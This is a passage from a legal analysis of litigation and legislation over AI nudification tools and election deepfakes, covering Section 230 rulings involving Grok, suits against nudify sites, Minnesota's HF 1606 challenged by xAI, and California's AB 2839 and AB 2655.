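If other judges follow these two rulings, xAI could be liable when Grok makes a picture but not when X recommends one that a person made with other software. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman reads *Bouck* as a sign that Section 230 may offer little protection for anything new that a model produces. But the judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed, and other judges in the same court, where the California class actions are pending, don't have to agree.

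The *Bouck* investors also lost in the end. The judge dismissed their case in June because federal securities law would bar their state claims if Meta had helped create false statements about shares. The victims of Grok don't face that obstacle, but they too will have to do more than get around Section 230. To win a claim of defective design, they must generally show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial cause of their injury. Martin and colleagues list precautions that they say other developers take, such as rejecting sexual prompts and checking each picture before the user sees it. If a jury accepts that these were cheap and effective, xAI will find it hard to put all the blame on users.

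A separate ruling gives plaintiffs some leverage before trial. In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that the statute's great advantage for companies was ending weak cases early. A company that can't do that may have to hand over internal documents about its safeguards, or settle.

### San Francisco, Meta and ClothOff

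In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 nudify websites that, according to his office, had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's existing unfair competition law, which lets a city attorney seek up to $2,500 for each business practice that violates another law. The violations he alleged were of existing bans on deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and child pornography. The public version of the complaint redacted the sites' names to avoid advertising them. It named companies in Florida, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia and one individual, and included placeholders for 50 unidentified defendants.

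By June 2025, ten sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California. One defendant, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. This was a success for a single city, but a site that blocks Californians can still make fake nude images of them if a customer in another state uploads a photograph. The payment was also small for such a profitable business.

In January 2025 the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis reported that the nudify app CrushAI had run more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in two weeks, and that about 90% of its traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. That June, Meta sued the company behind the app, Joy Timeline HK, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its checks, and that such advertisers use harmless-looking pictures and quickly replace blocked web addresses. The lawsuit was partly a remedy for Meta's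 own failure to screen advertisements it had been paid to run.

With help from a clinic at Yale Law School, a New Jersey teenager sued the company that runs ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services, in October 2025. She alleges that a classmate used ClothOff to make a nude image of her from an Instagram photograph taken when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that a brother and sister in Belarus are in charge. In January 2026 the lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers. By then ClothOff was no longer in the main app stores, but it still operated through its website and the messaging service Telegram.

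### How much money the market makes

Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over six months. The two counts cover different sites and use different methods, so they don't show a decline.

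Indicator also estimated that the sites might make up to $36 million a year. It could estimate earnings for only 18 of them, using their prices and the traffic they sent to payment pages. The annual figure is based on the top of its six-month range, which was $2.6 million to $18.4 million. Even at the bottom of that range, Briver's $100,000 would seem too small to deter the sites.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 102 apps in Apple's and Google's app stores that could digitally undress people, with combined revenue of $117 million. That total includes money from customers who used the apps for ordinary photo editing or face swaps, so it overstates the market for nudification. But the report's findings suggest that much of the supply was in the official stores rather than on obscure websites.

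### Why the small operators survive

A lawsuit needs a named defendant, and nudify sites rarely publish their owners' names. In 2024, the Guardian traced a payment for ClothOff to a London company that supposedly sold materials for architects but appeared to be a front. Investigators can sometimes trace such payments to a person, but this can take months, and an owner can open a new site in a day.

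Finding the owner may not help if that person lives abroad. An American court can order a foreign company to pay if the company did enough business with Americans, but collecting the money usually requires a court in the owner's country to enforce the judgment. That court may refuse, and a shell company may have no assets to seize. Meta avoided part of this problem by suing in Hong Kong, which few victims could afford to do.

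Downloadable models are harder to control than websites because nobody has to run a service. Once someone has saved a model such as Stable Diffusion to a laptop, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did, no company can refuse a prompt or report it. Lawfare notes that researchers had long expected most of the abuse to come from such models and to circulate in hidden chats. But millions of people evidently preferred Grok, a free tool built into an app they already used. Shutting down easy-to-use tools could therefore prevent many abusive images, even though determined offenders would still have the models.

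Many of the customers are schoolchildren, whom federal prosecutors rarely charge. In the New Jersey case, the local authorities also declined to prosecute, citing the difficulty of getting evidence from the suspects' phones. Schools can act faster (a Beverly Hills middle school expelled five pupils in 2024), but they can't recover images that have already spread. These limits are a strong reason to concentrate on suppliers, since a teenager who finds no app in the store may not look further.

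### Which intermediaries can help

Nudify sites depend on ordinary companies to reach customers and collect money, and these companies are easy to identify and locate. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the 85 sites it examined, and that 54 used Google's login system.

App stores have probably been the most useful place to limit casual use of nudify apps. Apple removed 28 apps after the Tech Transparency Project's report, and Google also suspended many. Neither company needed a court order, and removing an app keeps it from most of the people who would have come across it by accident. But the stores acted only after outsiders had found the apps, and ClothOff's survival shows that an operator can manage without the stores.

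Payment companies can affect even operators that no court can reach. Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 and cited pressure from payment processors. Its processor stopped handling its card payments that month anyway. Nudify sites can respond by disguising purchases, as the London front company apparently did, or by accepting cryptocurrency. Sites that rely on cryptocurrency still lose customers, because many people who would pay by card won't buy cryptocurrency.

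Withdrawing hosting can shut down a site. MrDeepfakes, then the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed permanently in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off and that it had lost data. The site displayed videos rather than making them, and it had years of material to lose. A nudify site has little to lose and can move to another host much more easily.

Action by login services has made less difference. In 2024, WIRED found that major nudify sites let customers sign in with Google, Apple and Discord accounts. Apple and Discord then cut off the developers involved, but a year later Indicator found that Google logins were still common. A site that loses a login button can also replace it with an email form, so it mainly becomes less convenient and looks less respectable.

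## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Virginia, Baltimore and San Francisco sued under laws that legislators had written for other kinds of businesses. Minnesota was the first state to outlaw the software itself. House File 1606 (HF 1606) makes the owner of an AI tool liable whenever a user manages to make a fake nude image of someone with it. xAI sued days before the law took effect, and a federal appeals court has since suspended enforcement, at least against xAI.

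In February 2026, three women told a House committee about a man who had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. They had known and trusted him, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He had been the best friend of Molly Kelly's husband for 20 years, and she was six months pregnant when she found out. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt, partly because she was helping to find the other women. The House passed the ban 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0, according to Griffith (2026) in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*. Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on May 7, and it took effect on August 1.

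### What the statute covers

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users nudify an image or video with it, or nudify one for them. An image counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

- It shows an "intimate part" that did not appear in an original, unaltered image of an identifiable person.
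- It looks real enough for a reasonable viewer to think that this part of the body is the person's own.

A person is identifiable if anyone, including the person shown, can recognize them from the image or from personal information displayed with it. A picture that doesn't show the victim's face could therefore qualify if she recognizes her own tattoo in it.

HF 1606 borrows its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's sexual assault law, where it identifies parts of the body that people may not touch without consent. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being." Including the inner thigh makes sense in a law about touching, but pictures of inner thighs are common in swimwear catalogs. The words "of a human being" also suggest that a man's chest counts. By contrast, the definition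 of nudity in the Minnesota Legislature's *617.292 Definitions*, which concerns sexual material and minors, mentions only the female breast.

Legislators had started with a narrower definition. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606 Latest Draft* (2025) took it from the state's law on intimate deepfakes, which covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and, on women only, the nipple. xAI's lawyers say the final law should have used the definitions in the deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*.

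The ban exempts any service that requires "technical skill" from the user, meaning substantial skill and judgment in shaping the result. This exemption protects Adobe when someone makes a fake nude by hand in Photoshop, but it does not cover one-click apps. It is unclear whether it covers downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion, which can take some expertise to set up but very little to use afterwards.

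The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law also bans advertising nudification services.

The prohibition does not mention consent or state of mind, so a company is liable even if the user nudified a picture of herself, and even if the company knew nothing about it and had tried to prevent it. Under the rule Texas adopted in 2025, a site owner is liable for a nudified image only if the owner knew that the person shown had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly when told about it, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026).

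### What xAI objects to

xAI filed a 38-page complaint on July 27. The company accepts that Minnesota may ban the distribution of AI-made nudes of real people without their consent, but says HF 1606 "extends far beyond that goal." It makes three main objections. The law is content-based, because it depends on what a picture shows. It is overbroad, because it covers many lawful pictures. And it imposes strict liability on a company for what its users do, with no safe harbor for one that tries in good faith to stop them.

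The complaint's best-known example is an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. Griffith quotes xAI's claim that the picture shows an intimate part (the breast) of at least three of the men. An app that made such a picture could owe Minnesota half a million dollars.

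Three invented uses of an image tool, all of them harmless to the person shown, help to test the arguments on both sides:

- **A medical illustration.** A surgeon uses AI to show a patient how she might look after breast reconstruction. The law would not apply to a textbook drawing of nobody in particular, but it covers this picture because the patient can recognize herself.
- **A consenting adult.** A woman uploads a photograph of herself in a coat and asks for a nude. The law plainly covers the result.
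- **A shirtless politician.** A voter asks for a realistic picture of a senator as a bare-chested boxer. The law probably covers it, depending on how a court reads the realism test.

### Is an editing feature speech?

Minnesota first replies that HF 1606 regulates conduct, because it only determines whether a tool may have a certain feature. The state relies on rulings about other software. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and compared selling them to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. In 2026, another court held that the code for printing a gun was not expressive. If HF 1606 is similar, it faces intermediate scrutiny at most.

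The comparison is flawed because a lock pick opens a door and the gun code produces a gun, but Grok's editing feature produces a picture, which the First Amendment protects. Whether the feature is legal also depends entirely on what the picture shows. The voter may use it to give the senator a hat but not to remove the senator's shirt. The state answers that the law's purpose is to prevent harm, not to suppress a message, and that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike. That shows the law is neutral between viewpoints, but such a law can still be content-based. By the state's reasoning, a legislature could also ban image software from drawing elected officials at all and call the ban a rule about product features.

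The state's second reply is that the speakers are xAI's users, not xAI. xAI's own complaint describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create," a description that helps xAI because its defense under Section 230 depends on the pictures coming from somebody else. But the argument could also hurt Minnesota's case, because if users supply the pictures, Section 230 may protect xAI from the state's penalties, and HF 1606 expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged. (xAI has not sued on that ground. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims.) The state also argues in its brief that Grok disseminates a nudified image as soon as it delivers it to the user, which makes xAI sound very much like a distributor of speech.

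xAI might not need to be the speaker anyway. In a case that xAI cites, *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper, although nobody thinks that ink is speech. Minnesota points out that the plaintiff there was a newspaper, which used the ink to publish its own views.

The overbreadth rule also lets a company argue on behalf of other speakers if it shares their interests. The state says xAI doesn't, because the company forbids its users to nudify real people and has sued some who did. This is a good argument against letting xAI speak for the woman who wants a nude of herself, since xAI's policy seems to prohibit her request, but a poor one against letting it speak for the voter with the boxing picture, since xAI wants to provide that picture as much as the voter wants it.

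Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, told MPR News in *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whose rights count when someone uses AI to make an image. The rights could be those of the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result. Kosseff guessed that some combination of them would count.

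### How much lawful speech does the ban cover?

If HF 1606 does restrict speech, xAI must still show under *Moody* that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota argues that it can plainly forbid a tool to make three kinds of image: child pornography, obscenity and nonconsensual sexual images. It is right about the first two, although a generated image that shows no real child raises the difficulties in *Free Speech Coalition*. The third is less certain, since *Casillas* upheld a ban on sharing such images only after applying strict scrutiny. The state adds that xAI has published figures on abuse but none on how many lawful images the ban would affect. The missing figures weaken xAI's challenge because xAI has the burden of proof.

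The comparison may depend mostly on pictures of people in swimwear. In its brief, the state distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom software puts into one, and says the ban reaches only the second. On that reading, HF 1606 covers the bikini pictures that caused much of the outcry over Grok and that the TAKE IT DOWN Act misses. These could easily be the largest group of pictures the law covers, and no court appears to have decided whether a state may ban them. xAI's facial challenge looks strong if a state may not, but if it may, a few pictures of shirtless senators will not be enough to invalidate the statute.

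At a hearing in August, the state cited research that around 95% of deepfakes and manipulated images are nonconsensual and sexually explicit, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns explicit images and the dispute is largely about images of thighs and chests.

**Parody.** The state says the realism test "fully exempts parody and satire," because no reasonable person would take a parody as fact. A cartoon of a senator with absurd muscles is safe. But the statutory test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the viewer would believe that the event happened. Nobody thinks the cabinet went bathing in the Reflecting Pool, but a viewer could easily believe that the chest shown in that image is really the president's. A court could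 still adopt the state's reading by reasoning that someone who knows the whole picture is invented doesn't believe any of it.

The brief doesn't rely entirely on that reading. It says xAI's example, a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, is acceptable if made without an automatic tool, and suggests Photoshop. If the law already exempted parody, the choice of tool would not matter. The suggestion also favors people who know how to use Photoshop. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on most signs at private homes, partly because signs are cheap and convenient and many people have no good substitute. AI image tools are also cheap and convenient, and a voter who can't draw may have no good substitute for them.

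xAI objects that the ban applies even when people consent to nude images of themselves. Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the state would punish xAI for "allowing a user to nudify themselves." Minnesota answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It compares her to a teacher in *Green* who wanted to break the digital lock on a DVD to show a clip in class, but could have fast-forwarded to it instead. This argument works for an ordinary nude photograph, but not for a picture that no camera could take, such as one of the same woman as Botticelli's Venus.

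Leaving out consent is a bigger risk for the state than this one example suggests, because the lack of consent was a large part of the justification for the laws on real intimate images. Minnesota may have left it out because software can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed, and a user can lie by ticking a box. In one study that legislators received, fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent. But the state could have required a stronger check, such as a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph, or followed Texas in making liability depend on what the owner knew.

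**Medicine.** The state again answers that the surgeon can use other methods. She could commission a drawing, but that takes longer and costs more, and the ban protects nobody here because the patient asked for the picture. If Minnesota tried to fine a medical software company, the company would have an excellent as-applied defense. Such cases are probably too rare for a court to strike down the whole law.

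### Liability without knowledge

Courts have distrusted strict liability for distributing speech since *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. The city prosecuted Eleazar Smith over one such book, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The justices accepted that the law may punish the sale of obscene books, but Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who can be punished for books he hasn't read will stock only those he has. Because no bookseller can read everything he might sell, customers would lose lawful books as well as obscene ones.

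The Court did not say in *Smith* what state of mind the law must require, and it has since decided that separately for different kinds of speech. *Sullivan* applied similar reasoning to civil damages for libel in 1964. *Ferber* required some proof of a guilty state of mind even for child pornography, and *Counterman* set recklessness as the minimum for threats. xAI's most useful precedent may be *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992), from the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota. That court relied on the same principle when it struck down a Missouri law against renting violent videos to minors, partly because a shop could be liable without knowing what was on the tape.

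Unlike a bookseller, xAI can have software inspect everything it supplies, because Grok produces each picture on request. But the software would have to judge whether the person is real, whether the original photograph already showed the body part, and whether the result looks authentic, and it would sometimes be wrong. Even if only one edit in a million broke the law, the maximum penalty would average 50 cents an edit. The attorney general would miss most violations and a judge could impose far less, but a careful company might still decide to stop editing pictures of people in anything revealing. The surgeon, the woman in the coat and the voter would then lose the tool, much as Smith's customers might have lost the chance to buy lawful books.

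Something like this may already have happened. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. In its brief, the state emphasizes that xAI can switch off the relevant feature selectively, and cites this as evidence that the law puts little burden on the company. The effect on xAI's users depends on how many lawful pictures they lose along with the unlawful ones, which neither side has measured.

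Minnesota defends strict liability mainly by arguing that xAI already knows its tool is being abused. The company reports tens of thousands of cases, so the state says it can't "play the proverbial ostrich." This is a fair criticism of xAI, but that knowledge weakens the case for strict liability. A company that knows its tool regularly produces illegal images and does too little about it may well be reckless, so Minnesota could probably pursue it under a law that required recklessness. The state also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to sue the makers of file-sharing software because suing every user was unrealistic. But the defendants in *Grokster* had distributed the software to promote infringement, and the Court made that intent a condition of liability.

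The state's better argument is that Grok is a product. Manufacturers have to pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care, and this is not generally thought to violate the First Amendment. The brief cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida treated an AI chatbot app as a product in a liability suit. So the dispute over strict liability largely depends on whether HF 1606 regulates a machine or the pictures it makes.

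A state-of-mind requirement would protect a company that reasonably believed the woman in the coat had uploaded her own photograph, but not the surgeon's software company, which knows what it is making and needs an exception for consent. The voter needs a definition that leaves out men's chests. Minnesota could make all three changes and still punish the owner of a typical nudify site, who advertises the service and knows what customers use it for.

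In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) writes that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. In the July interview, Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, chiefly that the Minnesota law has no exception for consent, but that Minnesota was better placed than California, whose election deepfake law restricted political speech.

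### An injunction without reasons

xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank's *Order* (2026) refused it on July 31, because a company that waits nearly three months after the governor signs a law does not seem to be in urgent danger from it. Frank cited an earlier ruling on Minnesota's election deepfake law, *Kohls v. Ellison*, which also counted delay against the challengers. He then scheduled a hearing on a preliminary injunction for August 19.

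The Justice Department filed a statement of interest the day before that hearing. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction. It argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that "states must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that slow the AI industry. States may generally go further than Congress unless the two sets of rules conflict, so the warning is mostly about policy. But the comparison with federal law does help xAI, which can point to the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a less restrictive alternative. Minnesota replies that the Act deals with images only after somebody has made them, and compares this to setting out buckets instead of fixing a leak.

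Frank denied the preliminary injunction on September 4. He found that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest favored the state, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. AI Challenge Watch points out that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The company appealed the same day.

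On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction for the duration of the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

Outsiders can infer a little about the judges' views from the order. A court deciding whether to suspend a law normally considers the challenger's chance of winning as well as the harm to each side. The Eighth Circuit also said this year, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, that even a First Amendment plaintiff must separately prove irreparable harm. The judges therefore probably disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI and thought its case was at least serious. Nobody outside the court can tell whether they were troubled by the law's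 inclusion of the inner thigh, the missing consent exception or strict liability. The order does not hold HF 1606 unconstitutional, and the judges who decide the appeal can still uphold it.

It is also unclear whom the order protects. News reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank only to stop Minnesota from enforcing it against xAI. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told federal judges not to issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the plaintiffs. If the Eighth Circuit granted only what xAI originally requested, Minnesota can still enforce the law against ClothOff and similar services, provided it can find their owners.

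No decision in the appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Any decision may not answer Kosseff's question, because Frank ruled only on delay, harm and the public interest. The Eighth Circuit could correct him on those points and send the case back for him to consider the First Amendment before it does.

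## California's two election deepfake laws

Unlike Minnesota's nudification ban, which protects the people shown in fake nudes, laws on election deepfakes mainly protect voters. They also restrict political speech, which courts guard more closely than any other kind. California enacted two such laws in September 2024. A federal judge in Sacramento ruled against both in August 2025, one because of the First Amendment and the other because of Section 230.

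### A fake advertisement and two bills

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a deep state puppet. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video the same day without saying it was a parody, and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several challengers, says in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that the legislature then sped up its work. One of the bills dated from February, so the video did not inspire it.

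Newsom signed both bills on September 17. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

For 120 days before an election, Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) banned people from distributing election material that contained certain "materially deceptive" audio, images or video. The term covered digital fakes that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. A fake of a candidate was illegal if it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of an election official, an elected official or voting equipment was illegal if it was reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the election's outcome.

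The statute also applied only if the distributor acted with malice, which it defined as knowing the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. This requirement protected someone who was fooled by a fake and shared it, but not a satirist like Kohls.

Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655) applied to websites and apps with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians a way to report election deepfakes, and then remove or label the ones that fit the law's definitions.

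### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 two weeks after Newsom signed it. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who had wanted to repost the Harris video. Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, gave his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) on August 29, 2025.

He first found that AB 2839 discriminated on the basis of content, viewpoint and speaker. It covered only material about candidates, officials and voting. It banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped the same candidate. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air fakes, if they added a disclaimer, but Kohls had that option only if his video counted as satire or parody.

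Requiring harm normally makes a speech law narrower. Defamation law also covers only harmful falsehoods, so nobody can sue over a flattering lie. But if Mendez's finding on viewpoint is right, a state that wants to be neutral must also ban flattering fakes, and so restrict more speech.

California's answer was that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. The table compares them in simplified form.

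| | Defamation of a candidate | Fraud | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth | Knew it was false and meant the victim to rely on it | Knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth |
| Harm | Damage to reputation | The victim relied on the lie and lost something | Reasonably likely harm to reputation, electoral prospects or confidence in the outcome |
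| Who can sue | The candidate | The victim | The government or anyone who received the content |

Mendez thought the difference in the last row was the most important. A recipient who had lost nothing could demand damages and attorney's fees, even from someone who had only republished the video. "I can sue," he had said at a hearing that month, according to Courthouse News Service's *Federal judge rebukes California laws targeting misinformation* (2025). In a campaign, supporters of the politician a video mocks would be the most eager to sue over it.

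The state also argued that a lie meant to manipulate voters causes a legal injury. Mendez replied that under *Alvarez*, an intent to deceive is not enough. That reads the case somewhat broadly, because Alvarez's lie about receiving a medal was not meant to change anyone's vote. But Breyer's concurrence does little to help California, because he was wary of punishing political lies.

EPIC, the privacy group, offered a better comparison in a brief supporting the state. Laws against impersonating government officials apply even if nobody loses money, and the justices in *Alvarez* did not question them. Other laws let people sue over the misuse of their image. Cloning a voice is a kind of impersonation, and Harris never agreed to the use of hers. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than these laws. Someone who reposts a clip of Harris isn't pretending to be her, and laws protecting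 a person's likeness have to allow satire.

### A compelling interest, but the wrong means

Because the speech did not fall into any unprotected category, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which both sides accepted as the minimum. He concluded that political deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing research submitted by the state's expert and examples of real deception, including the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire.

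The state lost on the means. Mendez listed alternatives that would restrict less speech:

- relying on existing law, such as defamation, privacy and copyright;
- banning only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- banning only checkable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting;
- letting only candidates who suffered actual harm sue;
- leaving the matter to fact-checkers and counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech, or paying for public education.

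Most of these would not achieve California's aim. A law about polling dates has no effect on a fake video of a candidate promising to close hospitals. Copyright protects whoever filmed the original footage, and a defamation suit may end years after the vote. The ruling therefore depends heavily on counterspeech, the only item on the list that can answer any election deepfake before people vote. California's expert called deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which X's users write to correct posts, and to Grok, which answers questions about posts. Mendez held that the state, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that such methods would fail.

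California also invoked *Moody*, arguing that the court should weigh AB 2839's lawful applications against its unlawful ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates on its face does so every time it applies, so there was little to weigh. This may be the most vulnerable step in the opinion. For viewpoint discrimination, he relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), which concerned a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. If the same reasoning covers any law that singles out a topic, *Moody*'s comparison would rarely matter for a deepfake law. Mendez added that the unlawful applications would regularly outnumber the lawful ones, but he did not estimate either number.

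### The label that would "kill the joke"

California argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear, because parody is not presented as an authentic record. But the state had said earlier that a voter who saw the Harris video could have believed it was real. Some readers take satire literally. The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that it had no basis in fact.

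AB 2839 let satirists publish realistic fakes if they added a notice that the material had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The notice had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and Mendez found that it would often fill the whole screen. The state compared it to the disclosures that campaign finance law requires on advertisements, which courts review under a milder test. Mendez concluded that the notice "would kill the joke," and he applied strict scrutiny instead because it forced satirists to change a creative work.

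Kohls had labeled his video in the title, so he evidently didn't think every label would ruin it. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the video is still on YouTube with a parody label and the notice "altered or synthetic content." Musk's repost gives the state its best argument for a notice inside the video, because it reached far more people than the original and didn't mention parody. That argument supports a small, permanent mark much better than one that covers the picture.

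### Vagueness and severability

Mendez also held AB 2839 void for vagueness, mainly because nobody can reliably say what harms a candidate's "electoral prospects." He gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might delight the candidate's supporters and alienate everyone else. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, she took no position. This was damaging because the video had prompted the governor's promise and the lawsuit, and a satirist can hardly be expected to know whether the law covers a video if the state's own lawyer won't say.

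The objection is weaker for "reputation," which courts have applied in defamation cases for centuries. California could have deleted only "electoral prospects" from that phrase, but the other defects would have remained.

Finally, the state asked Mendez to strike the rule on the size of the notice but keep the requirement to label parody. He refused. With the main ban gone, the law would have required labels only on parody and candidates' fakes of themselves, not on fakes made to deceive.

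The order is narrower than the opinion. It stops the attorney general, the secretary of state and people working with them from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. It does not stop a private recipient from suing another satirist in state court, although the satirist could cite the opinion in defense.

### Why AB 2655 fell to Section 230

AB 2655 required platforms to remove covered fakes posted in the 120 days before an election and to label certain others, including some posted up to six months before. Platforms had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to act, but had to act only if they knew or recklessly disregarded that a post met the criteria. Parody was exempt even without a label. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order compliance, but could not claim damages.

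Legislators knew the bill was legally risky. Alliance Defending Freedom quotes a state senate committee's view that it was "safe to say" the law would face a challenge and was arguably vulnerable. Legislators deleted a sentence from an early version stating that the bill would not alter any rights under Section 230.

X, the video site Rumble and the satirists all challenged AB 2655. Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 overrode the whole law, because it treated platforms as publishers of their users' posts. Publishers decide whether to take down a post, and adding a label is much like editing. The duty to accept reports existed only to support the removal and labeling duties. He also relied on a separate clause of Section 230 that protects services for giving users tools to restrict material. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order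 and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided.

California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, and the satirists agreed that the court did not need to decide their constitutional claims. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the Section 230 ruling. The platforms and satirists could then argue again that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, and the opinion on AB 2839 would support them.

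The state appealed in September 2025, in case No. 25-6138 before the Ninth Circuit. It makes three main arguments, which X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out in order to rebut:

- Section 230 protects editorial choices, but AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice about a covered deepfake, so it does not treat them as publishers.
- Platforms don't have to monitor posts, because their duties begin when somebody reports one.
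- Any penalty results from disobeying a statute, not from a decision to publish.

The argument about reports is the strongest of the three, since responding to complaints requires much less of a platform than inspecting every upload. But AB 2655 also required platforms to find and remove copies of fakes they had already taken down. X adds that Section 230 protects several activities besides monitoring, including removing posts.

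California's other arguments would leave Section 230 protecting almost nobody, because any law that orders a website to delete something takes away its choice, and any penalty under a statute comes from disobeying it. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) calls the claim that the law removes editorial choice "chutzpah." That claim also weakens California's First Amendment defense, because *Moody* protects the discretion that the state says it removed.

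X and the other challengers filed their answers in March 2026. No oral argument or decision had been publicly reported by early December. The briefs concern only AB 2655, so a ruling for California would not revive AB 2839. Even if the state loses, Section 230 would not stop Congress from imposing a similar duty, as it did for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

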